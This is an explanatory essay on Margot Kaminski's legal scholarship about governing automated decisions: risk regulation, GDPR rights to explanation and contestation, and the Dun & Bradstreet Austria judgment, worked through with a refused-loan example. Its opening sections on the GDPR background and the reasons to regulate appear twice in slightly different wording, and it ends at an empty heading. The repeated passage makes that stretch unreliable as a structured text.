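# Margot Kaminski on risk-based AI governance and individual rights

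## What does Kaminski argue, and how did the GDPR lead to it?

Margot Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado who writes about privacy and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Much of her work concerns decisions about people that companies and governments make with the help of AI, such as who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. Many proposals for governing these decisions would have companies look for and reduce the risks in their systems while a regulator supervises. Kaminski wants this kind of regulation, but she argues that the people affected should also have enforceable rights to an explanation, to contest the decision, and to a remedy if it was wrong.

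Kaminski took her model from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 and combines supervised risk management by companies with rights for individuals. Her background was in American technology law. According to her curriculum vitae, she graduated from Yale Law School in 2010, clerked for a federal appeals judge, ran Yale's Information Society Project from 2011 to 2014 and taught at Ohio State before moving to Colorado in 2017. A Fulbright-Schuman grant in 2018 and support from institutes in Amsterdam and Pisa gave her time to work on the GDPR just as it came into force.

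Kaminski first sketched the argument in an August 2018 review, *The GDPR's Version of Algorithmic Accountability*, in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) argued that the dispute over the right to explanation had obscured how much else the GDPR does about algorithms. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) set out the general theory, and most of what follows here comes from that article. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, Kaminski and the European data protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri (2021) linked the documents in which companies record their risks to the explanations that individuals receive. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) applied the argument to the United States, where recent proposals had concentrated on system-wide rules.

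In *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')* (2022), Kaminski later defended individual rights against critics who had given up on them. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she examined the alternative, risk regulation, and asked whether it suits AI at all, given its "policy baggage", her term for the tools and known problems it brings from other fields. Her most recent piece on the subject, again with Malgieri, is about giving affected groups a part in governance.

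### One refused loan

A bank might use software to score loan applications. If an applicant's score falls below the cut-off, the bank sends him a refusal without any employee having looked at his file.

A law can address this by considering all the bank's applicants together. Under risk regulation, regulators measure and reduce possible future harms across a population and accept the remaining harms in exchange for benefits. Suppose the software wrongly turns away two in every hundred people who would have repaid. A regulator might press the bank to bring that down to one, check that the errors do not fall mainly on one ethnic group, and then let the system run, because it makes lending quicker and cheaper. Our applicant may be that one in a hundred, and risk regulation by itself offers him nothing more. Kaminski sees the appeal of this approach. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*,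 a companion to her 2023 article, she grants that harms from AI tend to be systemic and large in scale, that litigators struggle to prove what caused them, and that some of them have not happened yet. These features make the harms hard to address through ordinary lawsuits.

The regulator will seldom know enough about the scoring software to write detailed rules for it. Collaborative governance therefore has companies work out and carry out much of the detail under public supervision. The law might require accurate and fair lending decisions, while the bank designs the tests, an industry body drafts a code of conduct, and the regulator inspects.

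One common tool is the impact assessment, in which an organisation documents the risks of a system and how it will reduce them. The GDPR would very likely require one from this bank. Article 35, as reproduced in *Data Protection for Organisations* by Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), covers systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The practice is still developing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a common *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* only in March 2026, as a version for public consultation.

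The bank does most of this work ex ante, before it has refused anyone. Individual rights here are legal claims that a person affected by an AI decision can invoke, and most of them apply ex post, after the refusal. The applicant might have a right to be notified that software made the decision. A right to explanation would give him meaningful information about how the bank reached it, and a right to contest would let him challenge it and have someone reconsider. A successful challenge or lawsuit yields a remedy, such as a corrected decision or compensation.

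### Three reasons to regulate

When the GDPR took effect, lawyers were arguing about whether it contained a right to explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions with significant effects that companies make without human intervention, and it lists some safeguards, but the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a passage that guides interpretation. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought the debate was too narrow. They warned that an individual right to explanation could become a "transparency fallacy" that gives people a false sense of control over complex systems, and they preferred other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments, codes of conduct and certification.

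Kaminski reviewed that article for Jotwell in 2018. She called it a must-read for American scholars and accepted its main point about the wider toolkit, but objected to its "almost offhand dismissal of individualized transparency". She wrote that a system in which companies assess and certify themselves needs some public oversight, or the industry may capture it. She added that explaining a decision to the person concerned has its own value, for that person's dignity and for the decision's legitimacy. *Binary Governance* develops both arguments at length. Kaminski had a draft by March 2019, less than ten months after the GDPR took effect.

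The article begins by arguing that algorithmic decisions are hard to govern largely because people disagree about why they should be regulated. According to extracts from the article on Wikibase Personal data's *Binary Governance* page, the dominant reason is instrumental, which means regulating to prevent bad consequences, chiefly error, bias and discrimination. Someone who regulates for this reason will want technical requirements before launch, audits, or an oversight board. In the bank's case, the worry is that the software refuses people who would have repaid, or refuses them more often if they belong to a particular group.

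Dignitary reasons concern respect for the person, and Kaminski distinguishes three versions. The first, which she describes as largely European, holds that letting a machine make decisions about a person treats that person as an object, whatever the decision. The second, which has wider appeal across cultures, is that automated decisions can fail to treat people as individuals. Software sorts people by correlation, so a bank may refuse an applicant who has repaid every debt because he resembles people who did not. The third, which is most familiar to Americans, concerns autonomy. Profiling narrows the options a person sees, and secret profiling makes manipulation possible because people cannot resist targeting they do not know about. Kaminski's example is the anger over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used personal data to target American voters before the 2016 election.

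These versions do not all support the same law. If a machine's decision is disrespectful in itself, explaining it does not make it respectful. The applicant needs a human decision-maker, and a legislature could provide one by banning fully automated refusals, without giving him a right to invoke. The complaint about categories fits individual rights better, because the remedy is a chance to say what the category leaves out, and the applicant is usually the one who knows. Protecting autonomy requires notice above all.

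Justificatory reasons concern whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate, and Kaminski links them to the rule of law. A model may rely on a fact that predicts default even though most people would consider it an improper reason to refuse a loan. It may also miss a fact that should change the outcome. Kaminski gives the example of a driver speeding to the hospital. A human official can see that the destination matters and widen the inquiry, but software can use only the information its designers thought to record.

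Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct serves fairness and contestability better than openness about the algorithm's inner workings. On this view, a list of inputs and weights would be no use to an applicant who wants a justification.

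## What does Kaminski argue, and how did the GDPR lead to it?

Margot Kaminski is a professor of law at the University of Colorado who writes about privacy and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Much of her work concerns decisions that companies and governments make about people with the help of AI, such as who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. Many proposals for governing these decisions would have companies look for and reduce the risks in their systems under a regulator's supervision. Kaminski supports this kind of regulation but argues that people affected by a decision should also have enforceable rights to an explanation, to contest the decision, and to a remedy if it was wrong.

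Kaminski took her model from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 and combines supervised risk management by companies with rights for individuals. Her background was in American technology law. According to her curriculum vitae, she graduated from Yale Law School in 2010, clerked for a federal appeals judge, ran Yale's Information Society Project from 2011 to 2014 and taught at Ohio State before moving to Colorado in 2017. A Fulbright-Schuman grant in 2018 and support from institutes in Amsterdam and Pisa gave her time to work on the GDPR just as it came into force.

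Kaminski first sketched the argument in an August 2018 review, *The GDPR's Version of Algorithmic Accountability*, in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship. *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (Kaminski 2019) argued that a dispute over one right had obscured how much else the GDPR does to regulate algorithms, and *Binary Governance* (Kaminski 2019) set out the general theory. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri 2021), written with the European data protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, connected the documents in which companies record their risks to the explanations that individuals receive. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban 2021) applied the argument to the United States, where recent proposals had concentrated on system-wide rules.

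Kaminski (2022) later defended individual rights against their critics in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) asked whether the alternative, risk regulation, is the right approach to AI, given its "policy baggage", her term for the tools and known problems it brings from other fields.

### One refused loan

A bank might use software to score loan applications. If an applicant's score falls below the cut-off, the bank sends him a refusal without any employee having looked at his file.

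A law can approach this problem by considering all the bank's applicants together. Risk regulation measures and reduces possible future harms across a population and accepts the remaining harms in exchange for benefits. Suppose the software wrongly turns away two in every hundred people who would have repaid. A regulator might press the bank to reduce that to one, check that the errors do not fall mainly on one ethnic group, and then let the system run because it makes lending quicker and cheaper. Our applicant may be that one in a hundred, and risk regulation by itself gives him no further help. Kaminski does see the appeal of this approach. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper, she grants that harms from AI tend to be systemic and large in scale, that litigators struggle to prove what caused them, and that some of them have not happened yet, all of which traditional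 liability handles badly.

The regulator will seldom know enough about the scoring software to write detailed rules for it. This is the reason for collaborative governance, in which companies work out many of the details and put them into practice under public supervision. For example, the law might require accurate and fair lending decisions, while the bank designs the tests, an industry body drafts a code of conduct, and the regulator inspects.

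One common tool is the impact assessment, in which an organisation documents the risks of a system and how it will reduce them. The GDPR would very likely require one from this bank. Article 35, as reproduced in *Data Protection for Organisations* by Malta's regulator, the IDPC, covers systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The practice is still developing. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a first version of its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* for public consultation.

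The bank does most of this work ex ante, before it has refused anyone. Individual rights here are legal claims that a person affected by an AI decision can invoke, and most of them apply ex post, after a refusal. The applicant might have a right to notice that software made the decision. A right to explanation would give him meaningful information about how the bank reached it, and a right to contest would let him challenge it and have the bank reconsider. A remedy is what he would get if a challenge or lawsuit succeeded, such as a corrected decision or compensation.

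### Three reasons to regulate

When the GDPR took effect, lawyers were arguing about whether it contained a right to explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions with significant effects that companies make without human intervention, and it lists safeguards, but the right to explanation appears only in a recital, a passage that guides interpretation. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that the debate was too narrow. They warned that an individual right to explanation could be a "transparency fallacy" that gives people a false sense of control over complex systems. They preferred other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments, codes of conduct and certification.

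Kaminski reviewed that article for Jotwell in 2018. She called it a must-read for American scholars and accepted its main point about the wider toolkit, but objected to its "almost offhand dismissal of individualized transparency". She wrote that a system in which companies assess and certify themselves needs some public oversight, or the industry may capture it. She added that explaining a decision to the person concerned has value in itself, for that person's dignity and for the legitimacy of the decision. *Binary Governance* develops both objections at length. Kaminski had a draft of it by March 2019, less than ten months after the GDPR came into force.

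*Binary Governance* starts from the claim that governing algorithmic decisions is hard in large part because people disagree about why they should be regulated. According to extracts from the article on Wikibase Personal data's page about it, the dominant reason is instrumental, meaning that regulation should prevent bad consequences such as error, bias and discrimination. Someone who regulates for this reason will want technical requirements before launch, audits, or an oversight board. In the bank's case, the worry is that the software refuses people who would have repaid, or refuses them more often if they belong to a particular group.

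Dignitary reasons concern respect for the person, and Kaminski separates three versions. The first, which she describes as largely European, is that letting a machine decide about a person treats that person as an object, whatever the outcome. The second, which has wider appeal across cultures, is that software sorts people by correlation and so fails to treat them as individuals. A bank may refuse an applicant who has always paid his debts because he resembles people who did not. The third, which is most familiar to Americans, concerns autonomy. Profiling narrows the options a person sees, and secret profiling makes manipulation possible because people cannot guard against targeting they do not know about. Kaminski's example is the anger over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that targeted American voters before the 2016 election.

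These versions do not all support the same law. If a machine's decision is disrespectful in itself, an explanation will not make it respectful. The applicant needs a human decision-maker, and a legislature could give him one by banning fully automated refusals, without creating a right for him to invoke. Individual rights better address the complaint about categories, because they can give the applicant a chance to say what the category leaves out, and he is usually the one who knows. Protecting autonomy mainly requires notice.

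Justificatory reasons concern whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate, and Kaminski links them to the rule of law. A model may link default to a fact that most people would consider an improper reason to refuse a loan, or it may miss a fact that should change the outcome. Kaminski gives the example of a driver speeding to the hospital. A human official can see that the destination matters and take it into account, while software uses only the information its designers thought to record.

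Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct serves fairness and contestability better than openness about its inner workings. On their view, a list of inputs and weights would tell the applicant how the bank arrived at his score, but not whether the score was a good reason to refuse him. This refines Kaminski's argument more than it damages it, since she too cares about justification, but a right to transparency alone could fail to give people the justification they want.

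### Why Kaminski wants rights and systemic oversight together

If the regulator succeeds completely, auditors will find that the bank's error rate is low and that its errors fall evenly across groups. This addresses the instrumental concern about as well as possible. But the applicant still has a letter with no reason in it, and nobody to tell that the unpaid debt on his file belongs to another man with the same name. An audit of averages cannot help him, because the data doesn't show that the debt isn't his.

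Systemic oversight partly addresses the dignitary and justificatory concerns too. An oversight board could remove an illegitimate variable from the model for everybody, which would help with the justificatory concern far more efficiently than leaving applicants to object one by one. Kaminski therefore argues that oversight alone is incomplete: "Only individual rights can fully address dignitary and justificatory concerns". The "only" is slightly too strong for the European version of the dignitary argument, which a ban could satisfy. Kaminski's claim is much harder to dispute when a decision depends on facts that only the affected person can supply.

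Rights on their own have the opposite weakness, because one applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell from it whether the bank refuses women more often than men. He may also lack the time to object, and Kaminski acknowledged in 2018 that it was an open question whether people would invoke their GDPR rights. In a broader critique, *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove (2023) calls rights an important component of privacy regulation but says lawmakers often rely on them for more than they can achieve.

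Her proposal therefore has two parts: individual due process rights and systemic regulation through collaborative governance. In American law, due process requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them. Kaminski would extend a version of it to algorithmic decisions, including those of private companies. She expects the two parts to support each other at some times and to conflict at others. They could conflict at a bank, for example, which may choose a simpler and less accurate model if it must explain every loan refusal, and may tell its regulator less if applicants can later use what it discloses.

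### The GDPR as a two-part system

Kaminski reads the GDPR as a working example of this design. On the individual side, Article 22 permits fully automated decisions with significant effects only in certain circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents, and then gives that person the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. People also have rights to see, correct and erase their personal data. On the systemic side, companies must build data protection into their products and assess the impact of high-risk processing, and the law encourages codes of conduct and certification.

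Kaminski and Malgieri argue that the impact assessment is both a form of systemic governance, because the bank has to examine its software early, and one of the "suitable" safeguards that Article 22 requires for individuals. A bank that has written down how its scoring system works and where it may go wrong already has much of the material for an explanation. They want companies to use the assessment deliberately to produce "multi-layered explanations", which would cover both the whole system and the individual decision.

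In extracts collected by Wikibase Personal data, Kaminski argues that an impact assessment should be a three-way conversation between the company, the regulator and outsiders such as affected people or civil society organisations. Under the GDPR it is mostly an internal exercise, or at most a conversation with the regulator, and the company does not have to publish it. Article 35 tells companies to seek the views of affected people "where appropriate", which leaves them a good deal of room to decide that consultation is not appropriate. Kaminski thinks excluding outsiders threatens both the substance of the rules and their legitimacy.

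In the 2018 review, Kaminski wrote that a system without public oversight "may be subject to capture" or at least lose important feedback. A year later she made a stronger claim, that collaborative governance of algorithms "will fail" without some public and stakeholder accountability. Her reasons support the earlier wording better, because they make failure likely but not certain. A bank and a regulator that talk only to each other may well settle on tests that suit the bank, especially if the regulator is short of money and staff, as Edwards and Veale say data protection authorities often are. Experience in other fields also supports her concern. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which compares impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights, warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics, because the people harmed may then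 have no adequate way to contest the harm.

### A second job for individual transparency

Even if the public cannot see the impact assessment, Kaminski argues, it can see the information that individuals obtain about their own cases. In her view, individual transparency in the GDPR has to serve the applicant's dignitary and justificatory interests and also provide accountability for the system as a whole. Journalists or non-governmental organisations (NGOs) would collect what many applicants had learned, work out what the bank was doing, and publish it. Customers might leave, the bank might change course to avoid embarrassment, and the regulator would have information to act on. Kaminski adds that the public may take in a personal story of discrimination more readily than an agency's statistics.

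Even someone who cares only about error and bias has a reason to want individual rights, because without them the systemic half of the GDPR may lack outside scrutiny.

Kaminski acknowledges that NGOs and the press would have to combine individual disclosures into an account of the whole system, which would be costly and slow and would take much coordination. She says only that this may be possible over time, perhaps with help from freedom of information law.

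Besides money, an NGO needs records from both ethnic groups to show that the bank refuses one more often than the other at the same level of risk. Those records must include people who got their loans and have no reason to ask for disclosure, and the people who do ask will not be typical. The bank could run the comparison on its own database. Individual disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for a published audit for finding patterns in outcomes.

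It is better at revealing the logic of a system. If one applicant learns that the software counts his postcode against him, he also learns something about how it treats every other applicant, because the same rule applies to them all. Courts can sometimes force companies to disclose this kind of information, but only if someone sues. Mostowy (2022) cites two Amsterdam rulings from March 2021 on access claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In the Ola case, the court required an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision.

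David Carroll, a professor of media design, had less success. He brought a claim under British data protection law to recover the data Cambridge Analytica held about him, then challenged the company's liquidation. According to Luminate's *The Data Delusion*, he believed his own file would help explain what such profiling does to democracy, which is very close to the dual role Kaminski has in mind. He lost his appeal. Luminate takes the case as evidence that individuals struggle to obtain remedies for collective harms. One claim against a company in liquidation cannot settle whether they do, but it shows how much can depend on a single litigant.

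Organisations can take on some of that burden. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou discuss how consumer groups, NGOs and transnational collectives can promote data privacy under the GDPR. The law lets these groups act for individuals in some circumstances. But Edwards and Veale note that it has no true class action, so combining thousands of small complaints against one bank remains awkward.

A harsher objection is that individual rights should not have this second role at all. *Privacy's Rights Trap* contends that they make privacy look like each person's own responsibility and crowd out structural reform. A legislature might, for example, use the applicant's right of access as an excuse for keeping impact assessments private. In her 2022 essay, Kaminski replies that rights are necessary but not sufficient, and that laws relying only on central, often ex ante governance run into predictable problems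 that rights can help to solve. The dual role is also a fallback, which she ties to the absence of policy changes. A more direct remedy is to let outsiders into the process, which her later work considers. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, written with Malgieri, examines a turn in privacy and AI law towards giving affected groups, often historically marginalised ones, a part in governing these systems.

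## What would rights to explanation and contestation give a person?

Lawyers disagreed about how the GDPR's passages on automated decisions fit together. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people that it makes automated decisions about them, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles a person to the same information on request. Article 22 lists safeguards for automated decisions, but only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision.

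In 2019 Kaminski argued that the GDPR does include a right to explanation, and that its rules on algorithms could prove "broader, stronger, and deeper" than those of the directive it replaced. Much depended on how to treat the recitals and the regulators' guidelines that accompany the articles. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, cite her among the scholars who read both together with the main text. Recitals are not binding, but a company that ignores the guidelines takes a risk because the regulators enforce the GDPR. Under the guidelines, revised in February 2018, companies should find simple ways to give people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but they do not have to disclose the full algorithm.

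Opponents pointed out that an earlier draft of the GDPR had contained a right to explanation and that the final articles did not. They also relied on the wording that Article 15 shares with Articles 13 and 14, an argument that Radtke sets out and then rejects in *Right to explanation*. A company gives the information under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so it can describe only how its system works in general. If the same words mean the same thing in Article 15, a refused applicant can learn how the bank scores people but not why it gave him his score. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the words should be read by their function, so the information has to be good enough for the person to exercise his other rights. They considered such information an explanation, whatever it is called.

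### A €10 phone contract

The case that settled the dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it showed her a score that indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the agency had not explained the assessment properly, but the Vienna authority enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required.

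In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this duty, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Lawyers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

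The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making such a claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The Court's ruling supports Kaminski on the main question and largely on method, since the Court relied on both Recital 71 and the guidelines. Like her, it also ties explanation to contestation, reasoning that a person who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. But the Court derived the right to explanation from the right of access in Article 15, whereas Kaminski's 2018 Jotwell review had described it as arguably one of the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires. The difference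 matters in practice because people have to request access, so a bank can send a refusal without an explanation and provide one only to those who ask.

How much the explanation will help is less certain. The Court's adviser, Advocate General de la Tour, wanted explanations that let a person objectively verify the link between the method and the result. AlgoSoc (2024) observed that this would be hard to combine with his demand for short, simple language, particularly where the algorithm is complex. The Court kept the requirement for simple language but did not repeat the verification test. *Dun & Bradstreet*, an article from Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, calls the result a "pyrrhic victory" for contestation, because people get no in-depth technical information and face a burdensome balancing procedure when a company claims secrecy. Being able to check how a result was reached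 matters a good deal to someone like CK, whose stated score contradicted her refusal.

### Explaining the system as well as the decision

Gillis and Simons object to the emphasis on individual explanation. They argue that information about single decisions will not show people what kind of system they are dealing with, and that companies should have to justify their design choices to regulators with the expertise and power to respond. For example, a bank could explain every loan refusal perfectly without ever having to say why it chose its method of predicting default.

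Kaminski and Malgieri also think the focus on the right to explanation is too narrow, but their multi-layered explanations, drawn from the impact assessment, would still include explanations for individuals. For our bank, the outermost layer might cover what the software is for, what data the bank trained it on and how often it is wrong. A middle layer might describe how it treats particular groups, such as self-employed people with irregular incomes. In the innermost layer, the bank would tell an individual applicant what counted against him.

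Each layer makes the others more useful. An applicant who learns that his irregular income lowered his score can't tell from that alone whether the result is reasonable, but he can if he also knows that the bank found its model unreliable for the self-employed. A reviewer can also compare the reasons the bank gives during a dispute with the assessment it wrote beforehand. How much applicants benefit depends on what the bank discloses to them. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that impact assessments have shortcomings and call for a model assessment designed for algorithms.

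### The case for a right to contest

Because an explanation alone does not change a decision, Kaminski and Urban argue for a right to contest AI decisions. They would model this right on due process and use it alongside system-wide regulation. The idea already had some support outside Europe. For example, Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions.

The due process tradition supports such a right for reasons similar to those in *Binary Governance*, namely accuracy, the rule of law and respect for the person. Accuracy is part of the test American courts use to decide how much process the government owes someone. They weigh the person's stake, the risk of error and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the cost to the government.

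CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* notes that due process already requires contestability across a wide range of government decisions. The Constitution doesn't impose this duty on private banks, though losing a mortgage may hurt as much as losing a government benefit. Kaminski and Urban would use legislation to extend the right to decisions by companies, because private firms now make many of the decisions for which due process was designed, quickly and in large numbers. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, adds that people often have few alternatives to the firms that judge them, that American credit law already requires private companies to handle disputes, and that firms benefit from learning about their own errors.

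One drawback is that human review would bring back some of the labour a bank saves by automating. The amount would depend on the number of challenges, which nobody can know beforehand. But only people unhappy with a decision will challenge it, so the bank would not have to review every application by hand.

### Rules, standards and grounds for complaint

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises two distinctions Kaminski and Urban draw between ways a legislature could design a right to contest. The first is between rules and standards. A contestation rule sets out details in advance, such as what notice people receive, how they complain and how soon they must get an answer. A contestation standard "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves the procedure to whoever applies it later. The second is between procedural and substantive rights. A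 procedural right gives people a way to object, while a substantive one also specifies what they are entitled to, and so what would make the decision wrong.

Combining the axes gives four archetypes, which Kaminski and Urban illustrate with existing laws.

| | Mainly procedural | With substantive rights |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | US copyright notice-and-takedown | Fair Credit Billing Act |
| **Standard** | GDPR right to contest | EU "right to be forgotten" |

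Under the American notice-and-takedown system, a copyright owner sends a platform a notice containing required information, and the platform removes the material to protect itself from liability. The user can send a counter-notice, after which the platform restores the material within a set period unless the owner sues. Copyright law supplies the underlying rules, but the platform only has to follow these steps and doesn't have to decide who is right. The system is fast and works at enormous scale, but it also makes removal the safe choice for a platform, even when the complaint is bad.

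The Fair Credit Billing Act covers disputed credit card charges. The customer has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. The Act defines what counts as a billing error. The customer need not pay the disputed amount until the dispute is resolved, which gives the company a reason to resolve it quickly.

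The "right to be forgotten" lets Europeans ask a search engine to remove certain results about them, for instance because the information is no longer relevant. The law sets out the grounds for removal, but Google largely had to devise its own procedure for weighing a person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. The GDPR also gives people a right to contest an automated decision, but it sets out neither detailed steps nor grounds for doing so. Radtke lists the nature and requirements of this right among the questions still open after the 2025 judgment.

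*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* reports Kaminski and Urban's advice that a contestation system should include meaningful notice and explanation, an opportunity for human review, and a process for correcting wrong or unjust outcomes. Their examples also suggest why a legislature should hesitate to let companies decide the remaining details. A bank that designs its own appeals procedure has an interest in receiving and granting few appeals. A detailed rule limits the bank's discretion and lets applicants know what to do without a lawyer, though it will suit routine disputes about facts better than disputes that call for judgement.

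### Contesting the refused loan

Suppose the applicant whose file contains another man's unpaid debt has all of these protections. The bank tells him by letter that software refused his application, that he can challenge the refusal, and where to send the challenge. Without this notice, he might assume that a loan officer had read his file.

The bank then tells him that his score was 585, below the cut-off of 600, and that the unpaid debt lowered it most. Without the debt he would have scored 640. He now knows what to dispute, which he would not have known if the bank had cited only "insufficient creditworthiness".

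He writes that the debt is not his and encloses proof of his date of birth, which differs from the debtor's. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the burden of proof should fall on the operator of the system. The bank would then have to show that the debt is his. This matters because it is hard to prove that one never borrowed money.

An employee with authority to change the outcome reviews the challenge. She has to look at the new evidence, because rerunning the software on the same file would produce the same refusal. People tend to trust a machine's output too much, so she may do better to examine the documents before looking at the score.

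She finds the error, deletes the debt and has the application scored again, and he gets the loan. If the bank bought the information from a credit agency, the agency must correct its records too, or the next lender will refuse him for the same reason. Stewart counts it as a distinct failure of contestation when a credit bureau acknowledges a mistake but never updates the record.

A purely procedural right does less for an applicant whose file is accurate but who objects that the bank should not count his postcode against him. The reviewer can hear his objection, confirm that the software used the postcode as intended, and uphold the refusal. The review cannot do much for him unless he has a substantive ground, such as a rule against discrimination.

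### What people need in order to contest

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes and who varied in how much they knew about AI. Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, a system to estimate the probability that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists. Each participant considered a scenario in which this system had flagged them, then described what they would contest, how they would contest it and what information they would want.

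The participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and put things right, but they also wanted to discuss it with officials and outside parties. They wanted help challenging it, both from the city and from other people in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible for what. They were responding to an imagined accusation, and people who have homes to rent out can probably deal with a city government more easily than most. Poorer or less confident people would probably need at least as much help. A web form and a paragraph of reasons would leave out much of what this group asked for.

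Stewart complains that explanation has received most of the attention while people lack the evidence to use it. A loan applicant may understand that the bank refused her because of her short credit history but still be unable to check the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. He examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, housing and credit. Of the 120 that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence, and in one of the 11 where they had none.

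The gap is striking, but it is weak evidence of what access would do for people who now lack it. Stewart accepts that selection effects almost certainly explain much of it, and 11 cases is very few. He also coded every case himself. In doubtful cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. His measure of access therefore partly reflects how strong people's cases already were. Separately, claimants in six disputes with online platforms had full access but lost all six, because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

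The argument is more convincing than the numbers. CK was given an explanation of sorts, but the decision to refuse her contradicted it. Stewart proposes a right to run modified inputs through the system and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing the model's internals. The Court of Justice's suggestion is similar, but the company would run the test and report the result. An applicant who could run the test himself could choose which facts to change and would not have to trust the bank's report of the result.

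### Who bears the burden

Using these rights takes considerable effort. Edwards and Veale feared that people would mistake a right to explanation for real control, and Solove has made a similar objection to privacy rights in general. The Regulatory Review's *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (2023) summarises his view that such rights give people an "endless burden" of unpaid, time-consuming chores, because they must make requests to one company after another.

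The objection is strongest against rights to see or delete data, since hundreds of companies may hold someone's data and he has no particular reason to start with any of them. A right to contest applies to one decision that has already hurt him, so he knows whom to write to and has a reason to do it. Even so, the people who write will tend to have time, confidence and good English or German, and they may not be the people the software treats worst.

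Structural rules can also prevent some errors better than individual rights can. If credit agencies had to match debts by date of birth as well as name, far fewer applicants would have a stranger's debt recorded against them and need to write a letter disputing it. Kaminski does not object to such rules. But somebody has to discover that matching by name alone causes errors, and the people refused credit are well placed to notice.

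Kaminski's 2022 essay, which argues that rights are necessary though insufficient, also defends them on political and constitutional grounds. Rights express the ideas of dignity and autonomy that lead many people to care about privacy, and Kaminski doubts that legislatures will pass privacy laws that lack them, or that such laws would work. She adds that rights may help privacy laws survive challenges under the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech.

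In a later essay (*Data Protection*, 2024), Kaminski concedes that complexity and corporate "shenanigans" leave individual rights "far from perfect in practice". She maintains that these rights play a significant role in the design of data protection law "whether they successfully vindicate individual interests or not", partly because an individual claim can bring a matter before a court that takes rights seriously.

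*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided two months later, strongly supports her argument. A complaint by one woman, CK, about a €10 phone contract established a right to explanation for people across the EU and defeated Austria's blanket protection for trade secrets. The case also supports Solove, because more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour, it went back to Vienna, where a judge still had to decide what the agency must tell her.

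## What does regulating AI harms as risks leave out?

By 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the EU were mostly choosing risk regulation for AI. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski examines what that choice entails. She had recommended impact assessments herself, and she calls the arguments for risk regulation "often quite convincing".

The main argument for regulating AI harms as risks is that lawsuits deal badly with them. Their cause is hard to prove, and some haven't happened yet. Someone who sues usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, but programmers may have built the system to find answers they didn't expect. Experts who can sort this out are expensive, and some harms are too small for any one person to sue over, although they add up across a population. A regulator that sets requirements before launch doesn't have to wait for an injury or prove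 who caused it, and a single design change can protect everyone.

### From a harm to a risk

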